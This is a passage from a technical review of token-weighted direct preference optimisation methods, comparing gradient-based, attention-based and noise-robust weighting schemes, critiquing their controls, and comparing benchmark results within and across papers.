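A large positive score means that making the token less likely would also make the preferred behaviour less likely, so the token gets a small weight. Suppose the preferred response is "It is Canberra." and the rejected one is "It is Sydney.", with invented scores for the rejected tokens of 4 for "It", 4 for "is", −2 for "Sydney" and 1 for the full stop. Their weights are 0.27, 0.27, 0.62 and 0.44. Tokens in the preferred response keep a weight of 1.

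The weights can only lie between σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(1) = 0.73, because the formula divides by the largest score in the response. Dutulescu and colleagues instead describe them as lying between 0 and 1, with conflicting tokens receiving close to DPO's full penalty. The weights averaged 0.489, so the method roughly halves the overall penalty on rejected responses and also distributes it unevenly across tokens.

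Computing a gradient for every token of a model with 7 billion parameters would take too much compute. The method instead measures gradients in a smaller set of about 160 million parameters, and uses a form of differentiation that gives the dot products for all the tokens of a response in one pass. This still took about 63 GPU-hours for 209,000 pairs, compared with 40 for a training run. The token weights come from the starting model and never change.

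They tested the method on OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using eleven benchmarks of maths, reasoning, code and knowledge, with three runs each. The method averaged 42.0% accuracy, compared with 41.0% for DPO and 39.9% for the model before preference training. It was best on eight benchmarks, but on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 29.8%, below DPO's 33.3% and the starting model's 31.5%.

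The one-point lead is hard to interpret because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's. In a further experiment, both methods used the higher rate at seven values of β. They did about equally well when β was large, including at 0.1, the value used in the main comparison. DPO did best near β = 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002, while GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and averaged 47.8% at 0.002.

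At this β they also ran two controls, which most papers on token weights omit:

| Weights on rejected tokens, β = 0.002 | Average of eleven tests | HumanEval+ (code) |
|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| Constant, 0.489 | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 |

A constant weight on every rejected token prevented most of the collapse. This supports the suspicion that much of the effect of token weights comes from changing the balance between preferred and rejected responses. Using the gradients added another 2.1 points, the best evidence so far that choosing the right tokens helps in its own right.

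The three coding tests account for about four fifths of the 2.1 points, and HumanEval+ alone accounts for more than half. The HumanEval+ result seems fragile. Its score fell to 63.0%, almost the same as with constant weights, when two group averages replaced the dataset average, but returned to 75.6% with four groups. A 12-point difference between such similar settings looks more like a failure that only some runs avoid, perhaps in formatting, than a steady benefit from better credit assignment. The random weights were also more spread out than the real ones, so shuffling the real weights would have been a fairer control.

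### Weights from attention

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, use the starting model as a judge. They show it the prompt and both responses, without the label, and ask it to answer "A" or "B" for the better one. When a language model produces a token, it combines information from the earlier tokens in different proportions, called attention. They take the last layer's attention from the verdict token to each response token, average it over two rounds with the order of the responses swapped, and rescale it so that the weights in each response average 1.

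The first token of a response receives a lot of attention whatever it is, so they reset its weight to the average. In the models they used, the first token had received about 8% and 13% of the total.

The weights are still very concentrated. In responses of about 270 tokens, the largest weight averaged 12% of the total, about 33 times the mean weight. By comparison, TIS-DPO limits its weights to 4.48.

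As evidence that the weights make sense, Huang and colleagues list the words with the highest average share of a response's weight, including "True", "Neutral" and "No". These words often decide whether an answer is right, but they also make up most of the text in very short answers, where every token has a large share. Multiplying each share by the length of its response would have removed this effect.

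*Se-DPO* and Huang and colleagues use the same form of loss but interpret a large weight differently. *Se-DPO* interprets it as a weaker penalty that lets the token move further from the reference model, while Huang and colleagues interpret it as a stricter penalty that protects important tokens from over-optimisation. The soft Bellman equations with a varying β support the second interpretation, although the larger gradient during training supports the first.

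They trained two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, a fine-tuned base model and the Instruct model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Method | Fine-tuned base: AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Fine-tuned base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.2 | 9.9 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 22.9 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| SimPO | 32.3 | 47.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
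| Attention weights | 21.6 | 49.7 | 60.8 | 52.1 |

For each model, the attention weights clearly outperform DPO on one benchmark and do slightly worse on the other. On MT-Bench, the Instruct model scored 7.2 with the attention weights and 6.7 with DPO.

The choice of weights seems to matter less than one would expect. Leaving the first token's excess weight in place gave the Instruct model a length-controlled rate of 61.1%. Asking the model to score the importance of each part of a response gave 58.0% on the same measure and 61.4% on Arena-Hard, the best Arena-Hard result of any variant, although most examples had to be dropped because the model couldn't reproduce the text. Weights from middle layers did worse than weights from the last layer. No run weighted all tokens equally at the method's β of 0.005, and none shuffled the weights, so the gain over DPO may come partly from the training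 settings.

### Weights for wrong labels

Preference data contain mistakes, and a flipped label makes DPO push every token in the wrong direction. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive weights meant to limit this damage. Let η be the chance that a pair's label is wrong, and let $\delta_t$ be the log ratio of the winner's token at position $t$ minus that of the loser's token at the same position. They bound the error that wrong labels add to the gradient, and minimize the bound with weights proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|)$, where λ is a constant. Positions should therefore count less when the label is doubtful and $\nabla\delta_t$ is large.

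Nobody knows η, and the gradients are expensive, so PORT substitutes a quantity that needs no extra computation on the model. It ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch on a scale from 0 to 1. With $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ as the ranks of the winner's and the loser's token at position $t$, the weight for both tokens is

$$w_t=\gamma\,\exp\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})\big),\qquad \gamma=1.5,\;\rho=0.3$$

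The caption of the overview diagram omits the minus sign, which the theory requires. If the current model finds the rejected token much more likely than the preferred one, the method treats this as a sign that the label may be wrong and lowers the weight. Over 8,752 tokens, the rank gap had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it captures about a fifth of the variation.

Comparing tokens at the same position is strange, because the tenth words of two different answers are usually unrelated. The comparison makes more sense over a whole response, since a pair whose label contradicts the model's own probabilities gets lower weights nearly everywhere. The evidence on where the weights act also concerns whole pairs. In a run on 128 pairs, the loss fell faster on those where the starting model already gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The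 method may also discount correct labels that contradict the model's probabilities, which are the labels the model could learn the most from.

With these settings, every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0. The average is probably near 1.5, and a constant weight of 1.5 would be equivalent to DPO with β multiplied by 1.5.

In the tests, Zhu and colleagues flipped labels on purpose and used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model for most comparisons. With 30% of the labels flipped on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions, PORT had a GPT-judged win rate of 67.6%, against 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, a method that selects training pairs. With a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, SamS was level with it, at 53.8% to 53.6%. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the share of safe answers was:

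| Labels flipped | DPO | Best rival in this test | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

DPO lost 7 points between the lowest and the highest noise, and PORT lost 3. When the chance of a flip depended on how close the two responses were in quality, PORT still led, with 0.49 against 0.44 for the next-best method. PORT therefore seems useful where labels are noisy. The tests don't show that varying the weights within a response helps, because none of the methods PORT was compared with weights single tokens and no run used a constant weight of 1.5. The theory also doesn't guarantee improvement early in training. When fewer than half the labels are flipped at random, its condition for improvement fails near the starting point, where lower weights remove more correct signal than noise.

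### Comparisons within and across papers

Two of these papers also compare their methods with older token-weighting methods on the same model and data. TI-DPO weights tokens by the size of a gradient and by their position. AAO gives less weight to tokens with a close match in the other response. The table shows each method's lead over DPO in points, measured by average accuracy on the eleven tests for Dutulescu and colleagues and by length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate for Huang and colleagues.

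| Method | OLMo 3 7B, eleven tests | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | +0.3 | – | – |
| TI-DPO | −0.1 | −12.9 | −13.6 |
| AAO | −0.5 | – | – |
| Token-level DPO | – | −10.9 | −11.3 |
| OTPO | – | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| The paper's own method | +1.0 | −1.3 | +11.8 |

In comparisons run by competitors, the older methods gain little over plain DPO or lose to it, but competitors rarely tune rival methods well. Huang and colleagues took tuned settings from earlier work for every baseline except the three token-level ones, and their TI-DPO run ended less than a point above the fine-tuned model before preference training. On OLMo 3, TI-DPO was level with DPO. The large losses in the right-hand columns probably reflect the settings more than the methods.

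Comparing scores across papers is even less reliable. Llama 3 8B Instruct, before any preference training, won 37.6% of its Arena-Hard comparisons in the tests by Huang and colleagues and 21.4% in *Se-DPO*. Both papers compared it with the same version of GPT-4, so the 16-point gap must come from the judging or the sampling of answers. After training on PairRM labels, the attention method scored 1.9 points below the DPO run in its own paper, while *Se-DPO* scored 12.2 points above the DPO run in its own, even though the attention method had the higher score (52.1% against 42.6%).
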